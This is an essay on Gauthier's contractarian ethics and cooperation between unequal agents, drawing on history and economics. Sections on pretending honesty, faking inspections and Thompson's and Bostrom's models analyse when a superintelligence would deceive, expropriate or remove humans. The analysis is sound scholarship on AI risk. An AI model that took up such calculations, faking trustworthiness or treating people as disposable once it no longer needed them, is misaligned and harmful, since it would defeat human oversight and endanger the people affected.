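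- *q* is the chance that, when a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, the constrained one fails to see what it is facing while the other sees its opportunity and exploits it.

In every other meeting, both sides get *u*′. A constrained maximizer gains *u*″ − *u*′ when it cooperates and loses *u*′ when someone exploits it, so its expected payoff is

*u*′ + *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) − (1 − *r*)*qu*′.

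A straightforward maximizer gains 1 − *u*′ whenever it fools a constrained one, so it expects

*u*′ + *rq*(1 − *u*′).

The first amount is larger than the second if

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′/[*r*(*u*″ − *u*′)].

The first term on the right compares what a cheat gains from fooling someone with what an honest agent gains from cooperating. The second reflects the risk of meeting cheats. If *u*′ is 1/3, *u*″ is 2/3 and half the population are constrained maximizers, the terms are 2 and 1, so constrained maximizers must be more than three times as likely to cooperate with each other as to fall victim to a cheat. This ratio must exceed 11 if only a tenth of the population are constrained maximizers, and 2 if nearly everyone is.

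If people guessed each other's dispositions by tossing a coin, *p* and *q* would each be one quarter, for a ratio of 1. That is never enough, because the first term is always greater than 1. When nobody can hide their disposition, *q* is zero and constraint is advantageous however rare it is.

The formula leaves out accidental exploitation. When two constrained maximizers meet and only one recognises the other, that one cooperates and the other unintentionally exploits it. Franssen, in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, corrects the argument to account for this but finds a more serious problem. The calculation suits one agent joining a population of people who simply follow rules, not two rational agents who each choose a disposition with the other's choice in mind.

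### Would a rational agent keep the disposition?

Suppose your partner has to move first and has already cooperated because of your constrained disposition. You would now gain by dropping it. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) argues that Gauthier has two ways to explain why you would cooperate anyway, and that each conflicts with something he says. The disposition might be a fixed mechanism, like a hypnotic command, in which case you would not be cooperating freely or rationally. It might instead be a new preference for cooperating with people who share it, but then you would cooperate because you wanted to, and nothing would be constraining you. MacIntosh favours the second interpretation.

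Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, rejects some critics' claim that cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is irrational by definition. He uses a simpler game to show what the usual definition of rationality may be missing. Two footballers must each go left or right, with no time to talk. Their team has a 10% chance of scoring if both go left, 11% if both go right, and none otherwise. Going right seems obvious, but a player who asks only "What should I do, given what he will do?" has no reason to go right unless he already expects his team-mate to. The players need to ask what they should do together. Sugden thinks constrained maximization is a version of this "team reasoning".

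Another difficulty is that dispositions come in more than two kinds. Boonin suggests in *Glaucon's Problem* that a person could be honest in most situations and prudently dishonest in a few, much as someone may lend money to friends but not to strangers. Such a person might seem honest enough to keep a good reputation and still rob people now and then. Gauthier would have to reply that others can detect this disposition too, which would require them to be very observant.

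### A partner who is hard to read

Gauthier's *p* and *q* describe a population in which everyone is about equally good at reading others. Now suppose that one agent is much abler than the people it deals with. It always knows whether they are constrained, so nobody exploits it by surprise. Let *a* be the chance that a constrained partner trusts it if it really is constrained, and *b* the chance that she trusts it if it is only pretending. By the same reasoning as before, constraint pays for the abler agent only if

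*a*/*b* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′).

The term for the danger of meeting cheats is gone, so honesty is a little easier to justify. But a good pretender can bring *b* close to *a*, and a ratio close to 1 is never enough to justify honesty. With the payoffs used above, half the population constrained, and *a* at 0.9, the abler agent's expected payoffs are as follows.

| Chance that a constrained partner trusts a pretender | Payoff if really constrained | Payoff if pretending |
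|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

An agent does better by pretending to be honest once partners trust pretenders more than half as often as they trust honest agents. The weaker party can't pretend successfully, because the more capable party would notice. She has to be honest to get a deal, but her honesty also makes her worth exploiting.

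She can protect herself by being wary. Cooperation is worth 2/3 to her, being exploited is worth 0, and refusing to deal is worth 1/3. So if she can't tell real constraint from pretence, she gains by trusting such agents only if more than half of them are honest. If she expects them to pretend because they benefit from it, she should refuse to deal, and then the abler agent gets 1/3 as well. It could get 1/2 on average by being honest and proving it to every constrained partner, so an agent that nobody can read may have reason to want to be readable.

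Gauthier saw this in the case of the two nations, which would each do better by letting the other detect its violations. Similarly, a more capable agent could open its records to inspectors or let others examine how it makes decisions. It could also leave a deposit with a trustworthy third party, who would keep it if the agent were caught cheating. Cheating gains 1/3 over cooperating, so the deposit multiplied by the chance of detection must be at least 1/3. If observers catch one case of cheating in four, the deposit must be at least 4/3, which is more than the agent would get in total by cheating undetected.

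Such arrangements can work between unequals, but only under demanding conditions. The weaker party must be able to judge the proof, or rely on someone who can, but an agent able to fake a disposition may also be able to fake an inspection. The proof must also cover the future, because an agent that could easily rewrite its own dispositions might honestly show that it is constrained today and then exploit its partner tomorrow. This is a more severe form of MacIntosh's problem. Finally, the stronger agent must need the weaker one's consent, since the being that can take the foragers' meat whenever it likes gains nothing by proving its honesty to them.

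A deposit also changes the reason for cooperating. Hobbes imagined a Fool who asks why he should keep an agreement when he would gain by breaking it. Hobbes gave a political answer, that a sovereign would punish him. A deposit gives the same kind of answer on a small scale, since the person keeps the promise to get the deposit back. Uzan-Milofsky (2006) writes in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* that Gauthier wanted to give the Fool a moral answer instead.

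### The terms of the agreement

Constrained maximizers also need to know which terms count as fair. Gauthier (1979), in *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality*, describes factories that pollute the air they all depend on. Each saves money by releasing its waste, but all could be better off if none did. A few factories suffer little from the smoke and would lose from a general ban, so the others would have to compensate them. Many different payments would leave every factory better off.

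His rule for choosing among such agreements is based on how much each party concedes. A party can claim at most what leaves the others no worse off than they would be without a deal. Its concession is the fraction of its possible gain that it gives up. The parties should choose the agreement in which the largest concession is as small as possible. The argument is that someone has to concede at least that much for there to be a deal, and nobody has a reason to concede more.

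Suppose two foragers have 12 kilos of meat that will soon spoil, and neither gets any unless they agree on how to divide it. One has a family that could eat all 12, while the other can use only 6. Gauthier's rule gives the first forager 8 kilos and the second 4, so each gives up a third of the most they could have received. Nash's solution gives them 6 each. When both can use all the meat and value every kilo equally, the two rules give the same split.

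Either rule will favour a bully if the bargaining starts from a situation he has created by force. For example, a strong man on an island might beat a weak man to make him tend a garden. Both would be better off if the weak man worked willingly and the beatings stopped, but that would hardly be a fair bargain. Gauthier excludes it with his Lockean proviso, which forbids bettering one's own position by worsening someone else's. Better and worse are judged against how each would have fared if the other had not been there. The strong man would have had no garden without the weak one, so the bargaining has to start from a position without the beatings.

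The bar forbids harming others but doesn't require helping them, and it allows a person to harm someone if that is the only way to avoid becoming worse off himself. If the strong man would have eaten all the island's wild fruit had he been alone, he may eat it all now and leave the other man hungry. In *Right constraints?*, Lehning (1990) also objects that nobody in Gauthier's theory agrees to the bar. People bring their talents and rights to the bargain, and their inequality carries over into the result. Lehning wants the parties to agree first on what rights they have.

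The weak also need a reason to hold out for fair terms. Gauthier argues that people should refuse any deal that gives them less than a fair share, because accepting such deals encourages others to offer them. As Koons explains, the philosophers Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman found a gap in this argument: a person who accepts unfair deals still benefits when everyone else's refusals discourage greed. In one of Koons's games, which is another prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each if both hold out and 1 each if neither does, but a player who gives in while the other holds out gets 3.

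Koons's remedy is for fair-minded people to shun anyone who accepts unfair terms, anyone who deals with those people, and so on. A person who gives in alone then gets a payoff of only 1, compared with 3 if they all hold out, so nobody gains by giving in alone. This works among people who can refuse unfair terms without serious hardship. But fair-minded partners would also shun a hungry labourer who takes a bad job because there is no other.

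### Gauthier on unequals

Gauthier thought cooperation could benefit everyone only among beings whose capacities are roughly equal or complementary. Otherwise, one party may gain most by coercing the other, and he accepted that his theory then gives the stronger party no reason to refrain. He placed animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "beyond the pale" of a morality based on mutual benefit.

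The agents can be somewhat unequal if their abilities complement each other, since a physically weak tracker and a strong spear-thrower may each need the other. But the rest of the argument depends heavily on equality. Gauthier, as quoted by Lehning, calls morals the product of a "rational agreement of equals". Uzan-Milofsky argues that Gauthier gets an impartial result partly by assuming that all bargainers seek mutual advantage, which amounts to giving them equal bargaining power.

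Gauthier also conceded that a society with better weapons or tools can often ignore the bar on making others worse off and still get the weaker side to cooperate. He thought the weaker side should go along with the arrangement if it is better than having none, but he called this acquiescence and distinguished it from the full compliance that people owe to fair terms. He admitted that his case for the bar assumes an equality between the parties that a gap in technology removes.

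Gauthier at first defended the details of his 1986 theory, but from 1993 he gave several of them up. In Uzan-Milofsky's account, he came to see the basic problem as an assurance game, which has the structure of a stag hunt, and put more weight on plans and trust than on maximizing. That change makes it easier to explain why people keep agreements they want to see succeed, but it doesn't help someone whose partner would rather have no agreement.

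### Carlsmith's objections

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith grants for the sake of argument that keeping a costly commitment can be rational, but he raises four objections to deriving morality in this way. The first is that Gauthier's agents keep an agreement they never made. If an eccentric had offered you ten million dollars to become disposed to tear out some of your hair whenever you heard a certain word, you would have accepted. But he never made the offer, so you have no reason to tear out your hair now. Gauthier must explain why one imaginary bargain binds us when so many others do not. Gauthier answers that following it brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. This may appeal to liberals, but it gives an egoist no reason to comply. A better reply, which Carlsmith partly accepts, is that agents who recognise each other avoid a great deal of fighting and haggling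 by going straight to terms they would have reached anyway.

The second objection is that, in Gauthier's theory, a victim's pain is only an indirect reason not to hurt him. If an egoist beats up a homeless man for fun, this is a mistake under the theory only because the disposition behind it is bad for the egoist. Carlsmith once thought this objection decisive but now gives it less weight. If moral reasons depend on what people care about, someone who cares nothing for the homeless man has no direct reason to spare him on any theory, and Gauthier at least looks for an indirect one.

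Carlsmith also doubts that rational agents would bargain under Gauthier's rules. Gauthier says that threats are empty because carrying them out would hurt the person who made them. Yet his agents can bind themselves to keep promises that hurt them, so they could presumably bind themselves to carry out threats too. Carlsmith finds it more promising to argue that both sides would gain from a mutual ban on threats. Even so, if a weak party resolves to reject any deal that violates the rule against making others worse off, and a strong party resolves to reject any deal that gives it less than it could get by force, something other than resolve has to settle which of them gives way.

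The last objection, which Carlsmith considers the most serious, is that moral standing would depend on power. He imagines two men, Big and Little. Each can create one happy day for himself or two for the other, so by cooperating they would get two each. Big can also get three happy days by burning Little alive. If Big cares only about himself, he does better by burning Little than by cooperating. The less Little can offer, the less Big has to gain from burning him to prefer it. Standing would also depend on who can deceive whom. A man might have moral claims against a clumsy swindler but not against a skilled one, and he could gain more claims by buying a lie detector.

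The bar on worsening others does not stop Big from bettering himself by destroying Little, because agents accept the bar as a condition of cooperating, and Big prefers not to cooperate. Gauthier, as Lehning quotes him, forbids taking advantage of other people "or, more precisely, of any other co-operator". The bar would protect Little if it applied to everyone, but it would then be a moral assumption that Gauthier had not derived from self-interest.

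Some defenders of contract theories think critics exaggerate how many beings these theories exclude. Eggers, in *A challenge to contractarianism*, points out that the agreement is hypothetical, so being unable to consent doesn't by itself exclude anyone. That removes one obstacle for infants and animals, but it doesn't help Little, who could consent. His problem is that Big does better without him. Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, goes further and argues that contractarianism can support equal standing for human persons in some respects and decent treatment for many animals, even if some beings have more standing than others.

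Little's best protection comes from other people. Big gains one day by burning Little instead of cooperating with him. If people who care about Little, or fear being next, would then refuse to deal with Big, and he would lose more than a day as a result, he has a selfish reason to spare Little. These people could make Little's safety a term of their own agreements with Big. Carlsmith replies that this leaves the powerless dependent on whichever bargains kind people happen to be part of. The protection also works only if Big needs those people and can't hide what he has done from them.

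Carlsmith thinks Gauthier's picture describes cooperation better than it describes morality, and that it captures much of ordinary life, where reputation and reciprocity matter more than philosophers tend to admit. He is partly worried about advanced AI systems, which might one day stand to humans as Big stands to Little. People who believe that game theory leads every rational agent to liberal morality may expect such systems to become cooperative simply by becoming intelligent. Gauthier's argument doesn't support that expectation, because intelligence makes an agent better both at finding good agreements and at seeing when it can do without them.

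## When the stronger party no longer needs the weaker

Big can always gain more by burning Little than by cooperating with him. Real parties more often need each other at first, and then one stops needing the other. This happened around the Great Lakes of North America, where French colonists and Native peoples worked out a shared way of living that later collapsed. *The middle ground* (White, 1991) covers this history from 1650 to 1815. White calls the region's Native peoples Algonquians, after the main language group. Many of them had come there as refugees from Iroquois attacks.

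### A shared world around the Great Lakes

According to Jennings (1992), in a review also titled *The Middle Ground*, the Algonquians wanted French goods but would not trade without diplomatic relations. The French wanted furs and made peace between hostile peoples so that hunting could continue. French officials also wanted allies against the Iroquois, a shared enemy. Neither side could get what it wanted by force. In White's words, the colonists "could neither dictate to Indians nor ignore them".

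Each side therefore had to find reasons that the other would accept. In 1695, a Huron chief whom the French called the Baron wanted to stop war parties from ruining secret peace talks with the Iroquois. He told a council that God spoke directly to a hundred-year-old man, who honoured the Trinity, urged everyone to obey the French governor, and hinted that whoever broke the truce with the Iroquois would be destroyed. Among his own people, the Baron could have reported a dream, but he knew that the French respected revelations and not dreams. The French commander, Cadillac, mocked the story. He also refused the old man's gift of beaver skins, because he knew that by local custom accepting it meant recognising the prophet. Both men used what they knew of the other's culture, though neither understood it very well.

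The rules about killings grew out of many such exchanges. White reconstructs several cases in the book's second chapter, which a Brazilian journal published in translation as *O middle ground* (2020). Under French law, the state identified and executed the individual killer. The Algonquians held the killer's whole group responsible, and the proper response depended on whether that group was an ally or an enemy. Allies could "cover" the dead by giving gifts to the victim's relatives, or "raise" the dead by giving them a captive to take the victim's place. Blood revenge was for enemies and for allies who refused to make amends.

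In 1682 or 1683, a Menominee man and sons of the Chippewa leader Achiganaga robbed and killed two Frenchmen. The explorer Daniel Greysolon Dulhut arrested them and turned down an offer of captives to replace the dead men. He called a council of local leaders, who ended up serving as the jury in a French trial, and then asked them to carry out the executions. They were too shocked to answer, since killing the men after compensation had been refused would have meant war with the men's peoples. The Ottawas pointed out that they had once spared an Iroquois prisoner at the French governor's request. Dulhut replied that the Iroquois was a prisoner of war while these men were murderers, but to the Ottawas, the French seemed to be killing their friends after sparing their enemies.

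Other Frenchmen nearby warned Dulhut that the relatives of anyone he executed would take revenge on them. He decided to execute two men for the two victims, arguing that a life for a life was the Algonquians' own practice. The Ottawas and their neighbours treated the executions as two more killings that required compensation. They gave belts of shell beads to the French and to the families of the executed men, and Dulhut gave presents to Achiganaga.

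Two decades later, the French and their allies were better at settling killings between them. In 1706, fighting broke out at Detroit among France's allies, and Ottawa warriors killed a French priest and a soldier. Governor Vaudreuil demanded the head of an Ottawa chief, Le Pesant, though he knew that no Ottawa leader had the authority to hand him over. After a year of negotiation, Le Pesant came to Detroit and surrendered as if he were a captive given to replace the dead. He escaped that night. He was nearly seventy and notoriously fat, and Vaudreuil found it hard to believe that he had slipped past the sentries. The French could now say that he had submitted, and the Ottawas still had their chief. The Miamis, who had wanted revenge for their own dead, soon killed both Ottawas and Frenchmen.

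By 1723, the Algonquians were applying the rules to killings among the French. When a French storekeeper killed a soldier with his sword and a court condemned the storekeeper to death, chiefs of the Kaskaskia people pleaded for him. One asked why the French would make up for losing one man by losing another, and reminded them that God forgives. Another said that Kaskaskia warriors had died avenging Frenchmen and nobody had avenged them. The French commander agreed to ask the king for a pardon, and the storekeeper went free.

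These improvisations became a regular procedure. The killers gave themselves up, the French held them during an investigation, the governor pardoned them, and gifts compensated for the deaths. If a governor refused to pardon a killer, or a people refused to surrender one, both sides thought the alliance was in danger. People reproached each other for failing to do their part, so the procedure was a norm as well as a convention.

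The norm called the governor a "father" and the Algonquians his "children". To the French, a father gave orders, but the Algonquians thought a father was kind and generous and could not compel anyone, and they complained when the governor fell short. Rough equality of power therefore produced rules that both sides could appeal to, even though those rules described them as unequal.

### How the accommodation ended

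White dates the final collapse to the time when Native peoples could no longer force white people to deal with them on shared terms. The United States could then dictate terms, which the French and British empires had been unable to do. Its citizens also had different interests from the fur traders, who needed Native hunters to stay where they were. Farmers who wanted the hunters' land gained when they left. Colonists who lived among the Algonquians had come to know them well, but Americans, who needed them less, went back to seeing them as alien.

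Historians disagree about how equal the French and their Native allies ever were. According to White, Gilles Havard thinks the French were masters of the region and used mediation to manipulate their allies. White replies that the methods of mediation were largely Native, and that French officials found the work slow, expensive and frustrating. The French had most influence when they gave goods freely and settled quarrels, and lost it when they used force. Jennings thinks White goes too far the other way when he claims that villagers, not imperial officials, determined events for a generation. He says the Midwest would still be tribal if villagers had been that powerful. He adds that French officials increasingly recruited warriors for imperial wars that did not benefit the warriors' own peoples.

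James Merrell found only mistrust and failed mediation on the nearby Pennsylvania frontier. White answers that mistrust was common around the Great Lakes too, but that people there made use of their misunderstandings. He also argues that historians who learn about both sides from colonial records can hardly claim that the people in those records could not communicate.

The case is weaker evidence about power than it first appears. Deloria (2006), in *What Is the Middle Ground, Anyway?*, points out that White's concept presupposes roughly equal power. If equality is part of the definition, a middle ground has to end when equality does, however people behave. Particular practices are better evidence, such as Dulhut softening his demands because he could not protect his countrymen from revenge. Even there, power and need are hard to separate, because the Algonquians were dangerous and useful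 at the same time and later became less so.

### The stationary bandit

A party too strong to resist may still want the weak to prosper if it lives off what they produce. The economist Mancur Olson argued this in 1993 by comparing two kinds of bandit. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, so the villagers have little reason to grow more than they can hide. A stationary bandit, who controls one territory and keeps other thieves out, does better by taking a regular share as a tax.

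Suppose the villagers grow 100 sacks of grain if nobody taxes them, and one sack less for each percentage point of tax. At a rate of 90%, they grow 10 sacks and the bandit gets 9. At 50%, they grow 50 and he gets 25, which is the most he can get. Because he gets half of any extra grain, he has what Olson called an encompassing interest in the village, and he would give up 10 sacks for an irrigation ditch that adds 30 to the harvest. A roving bandit would not, and neither would a ruler who expected to lose power before the next harvest.

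### Four ways to restrain a superintelligence

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) applies this reasoning to an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that gives no weight to human welfare. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. Thompson considers four situations, removing one of people's protections at a time.

In the first, a government can still punish the ASI. Stealing zinc is better for the ASI than buying it, but buying is better than stealing and being punished. So it buys if it expects punishment, and it should expect punishment only if punishing it would harm people less than letting the theft go. But an ASI could steal in amounts so small that no single theft is worth punishing, unless people are willing to take a loss now to discourage the next one.

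In the second situation, no government can punish the ASI, but people can move some of their production to a rival ASI's territory. If the local ASI takes too much, people leave and its income falls, so a patient ASI takes only a little so that they stay. Foragers got similar protection from changing partners. This protection fails if the rivals collude, if people can't leave, or if every rival would treat them just as badly.

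In the third, people are trapped with one ASI, which becomes Olson's stationary bandit. Let *S* be what it gets in the round when it takes everything, and *s* what it gets in each later round, when people have less to work with and less reason to work. Let *T* now stand for what it gets each round by taxing. With a discount factor of δ, taxing forever is worth *T*/(1 − δ), and taking everything is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). By the same steps as for the retaliation threshold, taxing is at least as good if

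δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

If *S* is 10, *T* is 4 and *s* is 1, the threshold is 6/9, or about 0.67. At a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 40 and taking everything is worth 19. At 0.5, taxing is worth 8 and taking everything is worth 11. Unlike in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, nobody has to decide to retaliate, because output falls once the ASI has ruined the people who produce it.

Thompson expects an ASI to be patient, because it can keep backup copies of itself and has no natural lifespan. But an agent's discount factor also depends on how likely it is to stay in control. An ASI with a 40% chance of losing control to a rival each round has a discount factor of at most 0.6, so it would take everything in this example.

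### When the land is worth more than the people

Thompson assumes that the ASI gets less after taking everything than it would by taxing. This is reasonable if human labour is the only source of zinc, but an ASI might remove the people and use their land, energy and mines itself. The threshold then depends on how much the ASI can produce without people.

| Income per round after taking everything | Discount factor needed for taxing (*S* = 10, *T* = 4) |
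|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 3.9 | 0.98 |
| 5 | none is high enough |

At 5 a round, the ASI gains more than it would from taxation, both immediately and in every later round, so it has no reason to wait.

Patience can even make the ASI more likely to remove people. Suppose the ASI loses 2 in the first round if it removes them and gets 5 in each round after that. It then prefers taxing them only if its discount factor is below about 0.86. An impatient ASI would leave people where they are, while a patient one would accept the early loss for the later gains. The ASI's long life protects people only as long as they produce more for it than their replacements would.

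Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the ASI, they can't leave, and the ASI is impatient. The calculation with replacement income shows that the first two conditions can be enough if people use resources that the ASI could put to better use.

### Taxation without standing

People under a taxing ASI might live fairly well, but they would share no norm with it that they could appeal to. The ASI would set the tax rate to bring in the most zinc, and if it found that people worked just as hard with less food, it would give them less. The Ottawas could tell the French governor that a good father forgives, and he had to give them some kind of answer, but an ASI would have to listen to a complaint only if ignoring it reduced output.

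Thompson accepts that the same reasoning applies to slavery. A patient owner would provide health care and education if the returns covered the cost, and would avoid cruelty that lowered production. This reasoning does not protect people too old or ill to work, unless the ASI would get less work from others by harming them.

An ASI might promise a fixed tax rate, or a fair hearing before it took anything, because people invest more when they trust that they can keep the proceeds. Thompson notes that human rulers have sometimes limited their own power for this reason. But those rulers usually faced nobles, cities or parliaments that could retaliate if a ruler broke a promise. If nobody can retaliate against the ASI, people can trust its promise only while keeping it benefits the ASI.

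### Payment in advance

The fourth situation looks the bleakest, because the ASI has no lasting stake in what people produce and gets only one chance to take from them. Thompson borrows the solution from Peter Leeson's research on trade with bandits in precolonial Africa. People produce just enough to live on, so there is almost nothing to steal. If the ASI wants more zinc, it has to pay first and collect later. Let *E* be what the zinc is worth to it after paying, *I* what it would get by ignoring people and doing something else, and β its discount factor for the wait between paying and collecting. It pays in advance if

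β ≥ *I*/*E*.

If *E* is 6 and *I* is 4, β must be at least two thirds. If the ASI could get 6 or more by doing something else, it would never give anything in advance.

In the models' payoffs, people do better trading on credit, or even living at subsistence, than when a monopolist taxes them, although Thompson says their welfare gets worse with each of the four situations. This is because the fourth model lets people choose how much to produce, whereas a being with overwhelming power might threaten them until they worked. People's threat to stop producing is strongest against someone who passes through once, and much weaker against someone who can stay and supervise.

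An ASI that needed nothing from people would have no reason to steal from them, but it might still ruin their air or water while doing something else. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop, and would be willing to pay more the worse the damage was. Their willingness would not help if they had nothing it wanted, just as mice in a field have nothing to offer the farmer for sparing them, however much being spared matters to them.

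### Trade with someone who is better at everything

Comparative advantage gives economists a reason to expect that people would still have something to sell. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an ASI can smelt 100 kilos of zinc or complete 50 engineering designs, while a person can smelt one kilo or complete a hundredth of a design. In the time each takes to smelt a kilo, the ASI could complete half a design, but the person could complete only a hundredth of one. If the ASI gives the person a tenth of a design for each kilo, both are better off than if they had worked alone. Thompson uses this argument to explain why an ASI would have human output to tax.

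The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the law should make such trade possible. If AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue for damages, they would have something to gain from peace and to lose by fighting. Without such rights, a capable system that expects people to shut it down or take whatever it earns has little reason to deal honestly with them. This argument is a good one while each side can still help and hurt the other.

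Comparative advantage means only that both sides can do better by trading than by leaving each other alone, not that trading is better than taking the other side's resources. In the example, suppose the energy that supports a person for an hour could run the ASI for one minute, long enough for it to smelt about 1.7 kilos of zinc. That is more than the person makes in the whole hour, so the ASI would get more zinc by taking the energy than by trading, even if the person worked for nothing.

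The principle also doesn't guarantee a wage that anyone can live on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, points out that horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but were sent to slaughter anyway. He makes a similar point about Native Americans, whose labour Europeans did not necessarily value more than their land. Dealing with people also takes time, so an ASI that thinks much faster than a person might lose more by explaining a job than it would gain by handing it over.

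Human work could still keep some value despite these objections. Materials and energy may be plentiful enough that an ASI has little reason to take the share people use, and some buyers may want things because a person made them. But whether the strong gain more from trading than from taking depends on quantities that can change and that comparative advantage alone does not determine.

### Why nations are less constrained than people

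If moral rules are rules for cooperation, they work best among agents like human beings. A few people can overpower the strongest man in a village, so he needs some of the others on his side. But several countries the size of Liechtenstein could not together overpower the United States or China.

Nations also gain more from conquest than individuals usually gain from violence. Someone who kills his neighbour can take her tools but not her skill, so to benefit from her work he has to hire, persuade or frighten her. A country that conquers another gets its mines, farms and factories, which make the next conquest easier. AI systems could be more like countries in this respect, because a system that seized a rival's computers could immediately run its own programs on them.

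Nations can also be self-sufficient in a way that people rarely are. Almost nobody can live well and raise children entirely alone, but Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns got by for two centuries with very little foreign trade, and North Korea survives, though poor and isolated. Economic sanctions are therefore a risky way to enforce good behaviour. They hurt a country that depends on trade, but the country also learns to manage without it, so later sanctions hurt less. The same could happen if people tried to control an AI system by withholding electricity or maintenance that it could learn to provide for itself.

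Cooperation can also shrink until it no longer includes everyone. Members of a group who deal mostly with each other may keep strict rules among themselves and treat outsiders as rivals. AI systems that traded mainly with other AI systems could develop a good morality for their own dealings that left people out. If one system controlled everything, it would not need a morality of this kind, though its many copies might still need to cooperate with each other.

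The usual remedy for unequal power within a country is a government stronger than any citizen, which disarms private armies, breaks up monopolies and taxes the rich. But then nobody can resist the government. Democracies respond by giving citizens equal votes, a kind of power that doesn't depend on strength or wealth. This works as long as officials and soldiers act on election results. Governments have also needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and a government that could replace them with machines would have one less reason to keep counting their votes.

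### The possibility of someone stronger

Every being considered so far stops needing to restrain itself once it is strong enough. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that no being can be sure it has reached that point. He thinks it likely that beings exist that are much more powerful than humanity or anything humanity will soon build. There may be countless advanced civilisations, because the universe is infinite or one of many. Humans may be living in a computer simulation run by someone else, or there may be a god. Bostrom calls whoever is most powerful at the largest scale the "cosmic host", and suggests that its members may have norms for dealing with one another and with newcomers.

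A superintelligence would then have a selfish reason to behave well. The host might meet the superintelligence one day, might already be watching it, or might predict how it will act and treat the things it cares about accordingly. The superintelligence would be like Glaucon's shepherd if he could not be sure the ring hid him from everyone.

Even a small chance of being seen could be enough reason to spare humanity. Suppose sparing humanity means giving up a millionth of what a superintelligence could otherwise have, and the host would take everything from a superintelligence it saw failing to do so. The superintelligence should then spare humanity if it thinks the chance of being seen is more than about one in a million. This reason is stronger for a being that is easy to satisfy. Bostrom observes that most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. A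 being with that attitude would care much less about gaining the extra millionth than about losing what it already had.

But nobody knows what the host wants. It might punish a superintelligence for harming weaker beings or for wasting resources on them. If these possibilities are equally likely, they cancel out. Bostrom lists several ways the host might weigh different civilisations' preferences, including giving each civilisation one vote and giving more powerful civilisations more votes. Under the second rule, humanity's preferences would hardly count. It may be more likely that powerful beings want protection for the weak, since each might meet someone stronger. But a being confident that it was the strongest would not need that protection.

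Bostrom also gives moral reasons for respecting the host's norms. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment wants the window open, a passenger may have a moral reason to leave it open even if he is strong enough to shut it. A guest may have a similar reason to follow the house rules. These examples persuade someone who already cares about treating others properly, but Bostrom accepts that a superintelligence might recognise such reasons and not act on them unless it had moral motives.

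The selfish reason to spare the weaker party may not last either. Bostrom notes that some prudential reasons depend on uncertainty, and a more informed being might no longer have them. For example, a superintelligence might spare humanity while unsure of its place in the universe. If it later became confident that nobody stronger would ever find out or care, humanity could not make it uncertain again.

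## Sympathy and norms that outlast the need for them

A being that no longer fears anyone could still sympathize with those weaker than itself, or keep following rules it learned when it had to follow them. People do both, as when parents feed infants who can't return the care, or travellers tip waiters they will never see again. How far such motives would restrain a much stronger being depends on where they come from and how much temptation they can outweigh.

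### From parental care to sympathy

A parent could abandon an infant at almost no risk, and the infant has nothing to offer in return for care. Natural selection still favours care, because the infant carries copies of the parent's genes. In 1964, William Hamilton showed that relatedness gives an animal a stake in its kin, much as needing a partner gives a forager a stake in that partner. Between parent and child the stake is one half, so a mother who gives up 1 unit to give her child 4 gains 1 on balance. Care is more worthwhile when the infant is helpless, because help then makes more difference.

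Animals can't inspect each other's genes, so they rely on cues to recognise kin, such as a cry or a gaping mouth in the nest. These cues can mislead them, which is why a reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick much larger than itself. But helping too many can be better than helping too few. Suppose nine in ten of the crying infants a mother meets are her own, and she gains 1 by helping her own infant and loses 1 by helping another's. If she helps them all, she gains 0.8 on average per infant she meets. If she helps only her own and makes no mistakes, she gains 0.9, but this falls below 0.8 if she wrongly turns away more than one in nine of her own. Selection can therefore favour sympathy that extends to some strangers.

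Darwin expected sympathy to spread from the tribe to the nation, then to all nations, and finally to animals. Like van Schaik and colleagues, the philosopher Patricia Churchland traces the bonds between adults back to parental care. Her 2011 account gives a large role to the hormone oxytocin, and some of the evidence about it has since weakened. In the best-known experiment, a nasal spray of oxytocin seemed to make people more trusting, but a large replication in 2020 found no overall effect.

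Sympathy responds to need rather than bargaining power, so it doesn't require equality. That is why Hume could rely on it to protect the powerless creatures he imagined. It is also peculiar to animals whose ancestors raised helpless young, and it is strongest towards those we can see and hear.

### How people treat animals

Animals are by far the largest group of beings who can neither bargain with us nor retaliate, yet people protect them at some cost. The European Union banned the barren battery cage for laying hens in 2012, though it still allows larger cages. In 2022, Britain passed a law that recognises octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient, after a scientific review found good evidence that they are. People campaigned on the animals' behalf, and some of them wanted nothing for themselves.

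People also use animals on an enormous scale. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization counts more than 80 billion land animals slaughtered for food each year, most of them chickens. Alison Mood and Phil Brooke estimated in 2024 that fishing fleets catch between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion wild fish a year. The animals used most often have the least protection in many cases. The main American law on humane slaughter covers cattle, pigs and sheep but not poultry, although birds are more than 90% of the land animals Americans kill for food.

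A small amount of sympathy would produce roughly this pattern, in which people reject pointless cruelty but accept cruelty that profits them. Suppose a person gives an animal's welfare one hundredth of the weight she gives her own. She will not hurt it for a pleasure worth less than a hundredth of its pain, so she disapproves of kicking dogs. But she will accept a cage that benefits her by more than a hundredth of the harm it does to the hen.

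The comparison with a being far more powerful than us is imperfect, and the differences could make sympathy either more or less likely. Humans could explain their suffering to such a being, whereas hens can't explain theirs to us. But people feel pain, as hens do, which helps them imagine being a hen, and a more powerful being might not share that capacity with us.

### Valuing a rule for its own sake

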